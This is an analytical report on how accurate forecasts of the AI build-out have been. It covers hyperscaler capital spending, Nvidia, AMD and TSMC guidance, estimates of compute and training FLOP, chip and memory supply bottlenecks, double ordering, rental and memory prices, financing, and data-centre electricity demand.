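The latest single-quarter forecasts of capital spending, by contrast, were too high. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion against an expected $55.8 billion. Microsoft's cash spending, which leaves out leases, was $39.4 billion against $45.9 billion, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*. The ratios of actual to expected spending were 0.92 and 0.86. Google's cloud revenue was 6% above expectations in the same quarter. Capital spending alone would have suggested that demand was disappointing, but the companies' customers were buying more than analysts had predicted. Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts was less encouraging, at 4% below expectations and almost unchanged from the previous quarter.

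Vanguard's yearly figures also make it possible to score a forecast that simply assumes spending will grow at the same rate as in the previous year.

| Year | Forecast from previous year's growth ($ billion) | Vanguard's figure ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 177 | 159 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 193 | 154 | 0.80 |
| 2024 | 149 | 241 | 1.62 |
| 2025 | 377 | 416 | 1.10 |
| 2026 | 718 | 777 | 1.08 |

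These figures, which nobody published as forecasts, are a useful standard for judging published ones. Their average error, calculated from logarithms, is only 7% on the low side. Individual errors are much larger, and the worst came when the boom began. Under the rule, spending would have kept falling slightly in 2024, but it rose by more than half.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* used a similar method with more data. It fitted a trend of 70% a year and projected $770 billion in 2026 for the same five companies, while company statements and analysts implied slower growth. So far the trend has been more accurate. Its projection for the first quarter was less than 1% too low. Epoch AI puts spending in the previous quarter at $140.6 billion, so a forecast of no change would have been 11% too low.

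Analysts expect spending to stop growing soon. Vanguard puts the consensus forecast at about $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028 and $1.1 trillion for 2029. If spending instead grew 70% a year from $777 billion in 2026, it would reach $2.2 trillion in 2028, nearly twice the consensus. Analysts have a better reason to expect a slowdown now than they did in 2024, because the companies are running out of spare cash. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital investment in the year to September, down 70% from a year earlier. Epoch AI points out that on the current trend this amount would fall to zero or below. The companies would then have to borrow more, sell shares or use their reserves.

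Research firms that estimate the whole market have also had to revise their figures. Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that the world would spend $400 billion to $450 billion on AI data centres in 2026, including land and buildings. In July 2026, IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* raised the firm's 2026 forecast to $497 billion. That may prove too high, because spending was $89.7 billion in the first quarter, no higher than in the previous quarter, and would have to average $136 billion over the remaining three.

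### Chip makers' forecasts

Nvidia forecasts its total revenue one quarter ahead. Revenue exceeded the midpoint of the forecast in all eleven quarters ending from July 2023 through January 2026. In the first of these, revenue was $13.5 billion against a forecast of $11 billion, a ratio of 1.23. Since early 2024 the ratio has stayed between 1.02 and 1.09, and the average for all eleven quarters is 1.08.

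If each forecast had been equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors independent, the chance of eleven low forecasts in a row would be one in 2,048. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia picks figures it expects to beat, because a company that misses its own guidance can expect its shares to fall. Nvidia also knows most of its customers' orders when it makes a forecast, so these forecasts partly measure how many chips its suppliers can deliver. Its forecast was still too high for the quarter that ended in July 2022, before the boom, when sales of gaming chips collapsed and revenue was $6.7 billion instead of the forecast $8.1 billion.

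Chip makers have revised their longer forecasts by much more. AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, expected in October 2023 to sell at least $2 billion of AI chips for data centres in 2024. It raised that forecast on four occasions and sold more than $5 billion, about 2.5 times the first figure. The product was new, so AMD had little past growth to work from, and it had described the first figure as a minimum.

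AMD's forecast for the whole AI chip market is a clearer example of a revision. In June 2023, AMD expected sales of more than $150 billion in 2027. Six months later, it expected more than $400 billion for the same year, about 2.7 times the earlier figure.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, forecast in January 2025 that its revenue from them would grow by a mid-forties percentage each year for five years. A year later it raised the rate to the mid-to-high fifties. Five years of growth at 45% multiplies revenue by 6.4, and at 57% by 9.5, so a modest change in the rate raised expected revenue in 2029 by about half. TSMC's forecast for its whole business was closer. It expected sales in dollars to grow by about 25% in 2025, and they grew by 36%, which made them 1.09 times the forecast.

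Forecasts with different end dates are easy to mistake for revisions. In October 2025 Nvidia expected $500 billion of sales of its two newest chip generations by the end of 2026. BriefGlance's *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026* reports that Nvidia later projected more than $1 trillion through 2027, a period one year longer. If the forecast through 2026 had not changed, the later projection would imply more than $500 billion of sales in 2027.

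Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also predicted that yearly spending on data centres would reach $1 trillion by 2028. The consensus forecast is now that the largest cloud companies will spend that much in 2027. Not all of that money is for data centres, since only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter was for its cloud business. Even so, data-centre spending may reach $1 trillion slightly earlier than Huang predicted, although his forecast sounded promotional when he made it.

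Sellers benefit from saying that demand exceeds supply. A customer who fears a shortage orders earlier, accepts a higher price and signs a longer contract. Some customers order more than they need from several suppliers and plan to cancel the rest, which makes the shortage look worse and appears to support the seller's claim. Claims of unmet demand also reassure shareholders and lenders. Cloud companies have similar incentives when they defend their capital spending. Such statements are therefore weak evidence unless the seller has committed money based on them.

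TSMC's forecast growth rate is more informative than AMD's because TSMC builds expensive factories that take years to pay for themselves, so it has more to lose from an inflated market forecast. Sellers have an incentive to forecast too high, but these forecasts were too low. That makes the misses harder to dismiss as salesmanship, though a seller that exaggerates current demand may still be cautious about next quarter's revenue.

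### A study that expected plenty of compute

In September 2024, the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, published *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether generative AI would cause a shortage of computing power. The study combined deliberately high assumptions about demand with moderate ones about supply, and projected that inference would need only about 34% of the world's AI compute in data centres by 2028. It concluded that computing power would probably stay affordable and widely available.

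The demand side worked as follows:

- By 2028, 20% of smaller businesses, 30% of large ones and 20% of government bodies would make substantial use of AI.
- Each employee would use 10,000 tokens a day at first. Each would also have one automated task a day, taking 500,000 tokens in 2025 and 2 million by 2028.
- Use per person would grow 60% a year, as mobile data traffic had.
- A typical request from a person would run through 5 trillion parameters by 2028, and one from an agent through 3 trillion.

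The study's "bullish" level for 2028 came to roughly 2 × 10^30 operations a year, mostly for agents. At two operations per parameter, each agent token would take 6 trillion operations, so the total is equivalent to roughly 28,000 trillion tokens a month. The world was processing about 13,000 trillion a month by May 2026, according to Exponential View, the newsletter that Azhar founded. If token use kept growing at close to tenfold a year, it passed the study's 2028 level before the end of 2026.

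The study also assumed that models would be much larger than they are. Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's calculation of the world's token capacity, uses 32 billion parameters for each token, about a hundredth of what the study assumed for agents. Larger models use more, but a rough guess from outside Anthropic puts its Opus 4 models at about 450 billion, still far below the study's assumption. The study therefore expected far too much computation per token, which partly offset its far too low forecast of the number of tokens.

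The study's forecast of supply can be checked sooner. It expected about 4 × 10^30 operations a year in 2028, with chips working at half their peak speed. An H100 at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations a year, so the forecast equals 128 million H100e. At the study's growth rate of 60% a year, that implies 31 million at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, or 0.64 times the implied figure. But the slowdown the study expected has not happened. At the recent pace of sales, the world would have around 138 million H100e by the end of 2027, a year before the study expected 128 million.

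The 34% also leaves out training, which takes about half of OpenAI's compute. Adding an equal amount for training and research would bring the total to 68%, not counting chips used to select advertisements or chips not yet installed. That would leave a much thinner margin for a forecast several years ahead.

The final figure is for 2028, so it cannot be scored yet. Evidence so far goes against the broader claim that compute would stay plentiful until then. Rental prices rose in 2026, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. Azhar and colleagues did warn that electricity could become the limit even if there were enough chips.

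### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is best known for predicting very rapid progress in AI. The compute forecast published with it was more moderate. It put growth in the world's AI compute at about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That path gives 18.4 million at the end of 2025, so the ratio is 1.09. Under the chip sales projection used above, the ratio for the end of 2027 would be about 1.4.

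The scenario was less accurate about its leading developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain had 2 GW of capacity by late 2025 and computing power equivalent to 2.5 million H100 chips (H100e). OpenAI, the nearest real company, had an estimated 1.9 GW and 1.74 million H100e, or 95% of the scenario's power and 70% of its compute. OpenBrain's figures imply 1,250 H100e per megawatt, a little more than Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's GB200. OpenAI, which still had many older chips, averaged 917.

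Many readers considered the forecast wildly aggressive, but it slightly underestimated the world's computing power and overestimated one company's. However, OpenBrain is fictional, and its creators may have meant it to be somewhat ahead of any real developer.

### Too much compute for Claude

Outsiders have made a large error in the opposite direction by overestimating how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were among the best available, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said the same day that some of the models had used far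 fewer operations than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

One estimate is specific enough to score. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic had first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now thinks that several of them fall below Kaplan's limit, which would make the ratio less than 0.33. Nesov now guesses that training used the computing power of about 25,000 H100s, half the earlier estimate. Nesov also cut an estimate for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 operations to 1.5 × 10^27. Both changes look larger in operations than in chips because Nesov previously assumed 8-bit arithmetic and now assumes 16-bit, which most chips perform half as fast.

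Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, though Nesov suspects that the largest, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. An earlier case of the same error appears in a note that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025. Anthropic had corrected a writer who called Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model. Its training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Outsiders had probably extrapolated from the largest training runs, which had grown about 5x a year. Anthropic instead got much of its improvement from better methods and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same score on Anthropic's measure of initial training, but their scores on its index of abilities rose from 130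 to 140. Anyone estimating each new model's compute from its abilities would have guessed too high.

This overestimate is weak evidence about Anthropic's total need for compute. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 25,000 H100s for about four months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so such a run would use about 2% of them. The estimates of its total capacity are based on power and spending, not on guesses about individual models.

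### Errors by horizon and forecaster

The table puts the scores together.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Time ahead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cloud companies' spending | Quarter already under way | 1.01 |
| Analysts | Alphabet's and Microsoft's spending | Within a quarter | 0.86–0.92 |
| Nvidia | Its own revenue, 2023 to early 2026 | One quarter | 1.02–1.23 |
| Cloud companies | Their own spending, last guidance | About two months | 0.99–1.04 |
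| *AI 2027* | World's AI chips | Nine months | 1.09 |
| *AI 2027* | Leading developer's compute | About eight months | 0.70 |
| Cloud companies | Their own spending in 2024 and 2025, guidance from around the start of the year | 11 to 14 months | 1.16–1.22 |
| Meta | Its own spending in 2023 | 14 months | 0.77 |
| Analysts | Cloud companies' spending in 2026 | 12 months | Up to 1.3 (provisional) |
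| TSMC | Its own sales in 2025 | 11 months | 1.09 |
| AMD | Its AI chip sales in 2024 | 14 months | About 2.5 |
| Azhar and colleagues | World's AI chips at the end of 2025 | 15 months | 0.64 |
| Nesov | Training compute of Opus 4 models | Estimate of an undisclosed figure | Less than 0.33 |

Forecasts of spending and sales made about a year ahead were mostly too low during the boom, commonly by 10% to 30%. Forecasts made a few months ahead were much more accurate. Estimates of physical quantities, such as chips and training operations, erred in both directions and included some of the largest overestimates. An error of 20% a year would compound to 44% over a two-year lead time, but hardly any public two-year forecasts have both a clear number and a known outcome.

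The forecasts in these rows are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all gave low guidance for 2025 within the same few weeks, before the same rise in demand. Their spending is also revenue for Nvidia, which uses much of it to pay for chips from TSMC, so one additional order can make four companies' forecasts too low.

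Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size. If *n* errors have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they contain about as much information about the average error as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.7, four forecasts are worth 1.3 independent ones, and twenty are worth 1.4. However many forecasts one adds, the total never exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The correlation here is a guess, but any high value leads to the same difficulty. More analysts and more companies from 2024 to 2026 would add very little, whereas a forecast from a different period, such as Meta's for 2023, adds a lot.

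## Chip supply and how forecast errors reach it

When an AI developer underestimates how much compute it needs, the extra orders pass through cloud companies and chip designers to chip factories, which are the slowest to respond. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, according to SemiWiki. If TSMC had started a factory in response to Anthropic's shortage in spring 2026, the factory would open in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

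### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory builds circuits layer by layer. TSMC makes the most advanced chips with processes it calls 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre. Other companies make DRAM, the working memory of computers, and stack some of it into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can send data to a processor very quickly. In advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a shared base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Server makers then assemble the packaged chips into racks, and a data centre operator installs them.

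| Stage | Tightest limit in 2026 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | 3- and 2-nanometre factories, and equipment for new ones | Customers plan with TSMC at least two to three years ahead |
| Advanced packaging | CoWoS capacity | No reliable public figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | DRAM factories, which also make other memory | No reliable public figure |
| Assembly | Ordinary server memory | No reliable public figure |
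| Installation | Buildings with power | Weeks to three months in a finished building |

Chen (2026) reported in September that TSMC's 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity were all short, and that Nvidia and Apple still took most of it (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Wei had called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026) (*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The news site t.media says CoWoS demand is growing about 80% a year and TSMC is trying to triple its capacity. At that rate, tripling capacity would cover a little less than two years of growth.

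The memory shortage began with HBM and had spread to almost every kind of memory by June, Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*. The research firm TrendForce attributed the shortage of ordinary memory modules, which server makers also need, to scarce components, limited packaging and testing capacity, and the difficulty of switching factories between products, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*.

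Installation has become faster. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware it received, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company has the chips. Epoch AI therefore estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if the delay between sale and use was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

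The scarcest input limits how many chips suppliers can finish. Suppose they have enough processors for 100,000 chips, enough packaging for 90,000 and enough HBM for 80,000. They can finish 80,000. If memory makers then produce a quarter more HBM, output rises only to 90,000, because packaging becomes the limit. A forecaster who had studied only memory would have expected 100,000.

### Why factories expand slowly

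TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). The world's AI compute has been able to grow much faster because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per wafer and because AI chips have taken a growing share of the wafers. That share can't grow indefinitely, and high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and ordinary processors, already brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (张, *台积电法说会*). If high-performance computing displaced everything else TSMC makes, its revenue would rise by only about half at the same prices and total output.

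Further growth therefore needs new factories, and the companies that make equipment for them face much larger forecasting errors than TSMC does. Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive, said in September that the company's forecast of its quarterly equipment purchases had risen 1.9-fold between December 2025 and July 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*). A modest change in the output TSMC needs could have caused this. Suppose a company with 100 units of capacity plans to have 110 next year, then raises the plan to 119. Its planned capacity rises by 8%, but it needs equipment for 19 new units instead of 10, or 1.9 times as much. If it then cut the plan to 105, its equipment orders would fall by almost three quarters even though its capacity would still be growing.

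Wei said in early 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware. The company has since raised the figure to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It has good reason to be careful, since its revenue fell about 9% in 2023 after the previous chip boom.

TSMC would also bear much of the cost if a factory sat empty, even though its customers get most of the benefit when one is full. SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, told the podcaster Patel (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, 2026) that a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million and has brought Anthropic as much as $50 million in revenue. TSMC's prices limit its share of that gain, and it reportedly plans to raise them by only 5% to 10% in 2027, to cover higher costs (CNA's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格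 基本漲幅5%至10%*, 2026). So even if TSMC shared its customers' forecast, it could sensibly build less than they would like.

TSMC is nonetheless expanding faster than before. According to Hou, it is building or extending 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad, compared with four or five at a time in the past. New 3-nanometre factories should start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan in 2028. In October 2026 TSMC added another in Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. That is sooner than Wei's two to three years, so TSMC had probably begun preparing the site earlier. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which adds some supply without a new building.

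### Double ordering

During a shortage, buyers often order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of what they order, so suppliers see more demand than there really is.

Suppose customers need 100 units a quarter and suppliers can make 80. Suppliers fill 80% of every order, so customers order 125 the next time, hoping to receive 100. But suppliers still have only 80 units, so they fill 64% of each order, and customers order 156, then 195, then 244. If customers need *D* and suppliers can make *K*, each round multiplies orders by *D*/*K*, although customers' needs haven't changed. Once suppliers can make 110 units, customers get everything they need and cancel the rest. Orders fall from 244 to 100, or lower while customers use up spare stock.

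During the chip shortage of 2021, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told *Time* magazine that some companies in the supply chain were stockpiling chips. When sales of computers and phones fell in 2022, manufacturers used up their stocks instead of buying more. Revenue at Micron, an American memory maker, fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 fiscal year to $15.5 billion in the next. Weak sales would have hurt Micron even without the stockpiling, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from over-ordering.

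There are signs of precautionary buying again. TrendForce expected computer makers to keep buying memory aggressively in late 2026 despite weak laptop sales, because they feared a worse shortage in 2027. Stockpiling now may reduce their purchases later. In *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) argues more broadly that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

TSMC tries to protect itself by planning with its customers and their customers, and by sending teams to American data centre sites to check on construction and power. These visits can reveal that a cloud company has ordered chips for a building it hasn't started, but not that two developers are putting up buildings to serve the same future users.

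### What prices can prove

Epoch AI's estimate that chip rental prices rose about 30% covers the early months of 2026. Later figures depend heavily on the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an hour on an H100 was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher. Comparing a transaction price from the spring with an advertised price from the autumn could therefore show a 30% increase even if prices had not changed.

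Newer chips cost much more to rent. In the week to 28 November, an hour on a B200 cost an estimated $9.52, up 4.7% from a week earlier, and an hour on a B300 cost $10.85, down 5.7% (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Rents on some multi-year contracts had fallen by 30% to 40% earlier that autumn, so compute prices did not follow a single trend.

Memory prices are a much clearer signal. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 / 1.04).

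Price and volume both rose, so demand must have grown. A cut in supply alone could have raised the price, but buyers would then have bought less. How much demand grew depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. If a 1% increase in price reduces purchases by 0.2%, buyers would have wanted about 1.4 times as much memory at the old price as they got. If it reduces purchases by 0.5%, they would have wanted 2.1 times as much, and if by 1%, 4.5 times. The price rise alone therefore doesn't show whether the shortage was moderate or very large.

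It also doesn't prove that memory makers forecast badly. They may have expected the demand and decided not to build for it because they had lost so much money in the last glut. Some of the demand may also come from stockpiling.

Slower price increases don't prove that a shortage is ending, either. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026), and it expects the increases to shrink to between 0% and 5% a quarter by late 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). But *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites sources who said the shortage was getting worse because manufacturers were restricting shipments, even as price growth slowed. Long contracts also keep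 some server memory within an agreed price range, however scarce it becomes.

AI developers often ration their services instead of raising prices. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 in November 2025, and that in April 2026 Anthropic was limiting use at peak hours and OpenAI set new daily limits for some subscribers. These three shortages would not have shown up in a price index.

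Expensive memory also distorts forecasts of capital spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending rises by 50%. If they spend $100 in 2026, $53 of it would go to things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it on things other than memory. Their combined spending on processors, buildings and other equipment would therefore fall by about 9%. A forecast of no growth in total spending would be far too low in dollars but might be fairly accurate about the number of AI chips.

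### How large a share two developers can take

Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than total chip production because other companies use most of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the two had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. After *t* years their share is

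20% × (4/3)^*t*.

That share doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years and reaches 80% in 4.8 years. Their share of each year's new chips has to rise even faster, because they need a growing part of a growing total.

| Years from start | Share of all AI compute | Share of compute added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

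In the sixth year they would need 126% of the new compute, which is impossible. The table's first year is close to what has happened so far. Dylan Patel said about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for these two companies, and he expects them to outbid others because they earn more from each chip.

The timing is sensitive to small changes in growth. If the world's compute grows 2.7x a year, as recent chip sales suggest, the two companies' share of it doubles in 1.8 years and reaches 80% in 3.5. If their own growth also slows to 3x a year, the share takes 6.6 years to double. Google, Meta and others want more chips too, so the two companies could hit the limit long before they reach 80%.

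Once they do, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. A developer that planned for 4x growth a year but got 3x would have 44% less compute than planned after two years. It would run short even if it had forecast its customers' demand perfectly. Past growth in a developer's compute is therefore a poor guide to growth after that point.

### Chips, money or buildings

For 2027, chip supply looks like the tightest of the three limits. TSMC said in October that demand still exceeded supply after it considered its customers' finances, data centre construction and electricity, and that it expected a worse shortage in 2027. As a seller, TSMC has reasons to say this, but it is also spending more than $60 billion a year on the assumption that it is true. Memory makers are signing more long-term contracts, and *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han,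 2026) also expects the gap between supply and demand to widen.

Finance has been less of an obstacle than one might expect for a young company. Epoch AI counts nearly $50 billion of debt for an Anthropic building programme that began when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors charged 5.75% on the largest part of the chip loans, which Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The difference overstates the guarantee's value, because holders of the guaranteed debt are also repaid first. But even the higher rate on all $34.5 billion of chip loans would have added less than $1 billion a year to the cost of the project, which has more than a gigawatt of chips and costs at least $10 billion a year.

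Lenders would have to provide far more to keep up with the developers' plans. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. At about the same debt per gigawatt as Anthropic's first projects, that would require roughly $690 billion in debt for chips and $210 billion for buildings, about 18 times what investors have lent so far.

The Information disagreed with Epoch AI, calling capital rather than compute the main bottleneck. It had interviewed executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that have to raise money for each expansion. Both views can be right, because a lender may be willing to lend against a lease only if a company like Google or Broadcom guarantees it. Financing has probably also become harder to get since early 2026, when Anthropic arranged most of its loans. Large cloud companies now have much less spare cash, and higher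 borrowing costs reduced some chip orders in the autumn.

In the longer run, money is the more fundamental limit. Epoch AI says that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the world's compute had to grow 4x a year for leading developers to keep their pace, spending would need to grow by about 4/1.3, or 3.1x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output. Dylan Patel expects more than $2 trillion in 2028, which is probably well short of what that growth would require.

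Construction can delay individual projects by months, and getting electricity can delay them further. But a data centre takes less time to build than a chip factory, and a developer can use several builders at once, as Anthropic did at its five leased sites. Construction is therefore more likely to determine where and when chips start running than how many the world has by 2028.

### Ways to reduce shortages

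Prepayment gives a supplier a reason to build before it is sure of demand, because the customer bears part of the loss if demand falls short. It also discourages double ordering. If a customer that needs 100 units orders 200 with a non-refundable 20% deposit, it loses the price of 20 units when it cancels the 100 it doesn't need. But a deposit can't make a factory open sooner, and only companies with cash or willing lenders can offer one.

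Long contracts have a similar effect on investment, but they shift the shortage onto other buyers. Suppose a memory maker has promised 80 of its usual 100 units to contract customers and can produce only 90. The other buyers get 10 units instead of 20, so a 10% shortfall in production halves their supply. This may explain why Han's sources expected supply from leading manufacturers to fall by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters, even though the industry's total shipments had been rising slightly.

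Developers and cloud companies can also design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do and OpenAI plans to. This lets them avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin and use software that suits their own models. But it adds little to total supply, because most of these chips need the same TSMC factories, packaging and memory. Amazon recently got more 3-nanometre capacity by expanding its chip designs, Chen reported, but that left TSMC with less for other customers. Using a different manufacturer would increase supply more. Intel offers a packaging technology that competes with CoWoS, and TSMC has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Musk plans to build.

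Resale markets can help fastest because the chips already exist. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX added capacity within a month. A reliable resale market would also encourage developers to order more chips, since under the newsvendor rule the best order is larger when spare chips keep some of their value. Resale is much less useful when every developer has made the same forecasting mistake.

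## Electricity planning under uncertain AI demand

Power plants and transmission lines last for decades, so mistakes in planning them take longer to correct than a bad chip order. Forecasts of electricity demand based on the number of servers manufacturers expect to sell have been fairly accurate lately. Forecasts that grid operators made by adding up connection requests have been much higher, and one operator didn't believe its own figure.

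### From chips to terawatt-hours

Grid planners need to know both peak demand, in gigawatts (GW), and the total energy used over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW load running for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh.

For a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the calculation might go as follows:

- Each chip, with its share of the other computing equipment, draws about 2,090 watts, for a total of 209 megawatts.
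- Cooling and other losses add perhaps 20%, which brings the site to 251 megawatts.
- If the site averages 80% of its maximum over the year, it draws 201 megawatts on average.
- Over 8,760 hours that comes to 1.76 TWh.

The share of a data centre's electricity used for cooling depends on the building. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* puts it at 7% to 30%, with servers using about 60%. Reducing a site's cooling share from 30% to 7% would cut its total electricity use by about a quarter.

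### Forecasts based on server sales

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, forecast that the world's data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030. They had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A key input to the IEA's forecast was the number of AI servers that manufacturers expected to ship in the next few years, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

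The IEA hardly changed the forecast a year later. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. Use grew 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's projection, but that year was easy to predict because companies had already ordered many of its servers when the IEA made the forecast.

The rest of the forecast depends on growth slowing. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but the IEA expects their use to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. It expects shortages to hold growth back, and its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks.

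The IEA's 50% is lower than chip sales would suggest. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If computing power per megawatt rose as much worldwide as it did at OpenAI that year, about 1.4-fold, AI chips' electricity use should have about doubled. Chips awaiting installation could explain part of the difference, and the IEA may also count buildings with a lot of older equipment as AI-focused.

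Shehabi and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a similar method for the United States. Their *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, or growth of 13% to 27% a year. The range is wide because the researchers varied both the number of AI chips sold and how intensively companies would use them.

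### Forecasts based on connection requests

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, forecasts ordinary demand with an economic model. It then adds the large new loads that local utilities report, most of them data centres.

In May 2026 PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* compared the large loads PJM had forecast for July 2025 with what utilities recorded. The recorded peaks total 8,167 megawatts and the forecasts 7,735, for a forecast ratio (recorded divided by forecast) of 1.06. But only four zones supplied usable figures for actual demand. The forecasts for those four total 7,566 megawatts, which raises the ratio to 1.08. Most of the error was in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia utility, where the ratio was 1.12. Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, cautioned that the forecasts may include more than data centres. PJM plans to publish the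 comparison every May, which will eventually show how accurate its longer-range forecasts are, a record that doesn't yet exist.

PJM nevertheless lowered its expectations for the next few years. Its January 2026 load forecast puts the 2028 summer peak 4,414 megawatts (2.6%) lower than the previous year's forecast did. Some of the cut comes from new assumptions about electric cars and the economy, but more comes from stricter treatment of data centres. PJM (2025) told its members that it now counts only projects with a signed commitment as firm. It also assumes that a data centre takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and uses 70% of the capacity it asked for, unless the utility can justify another figure.

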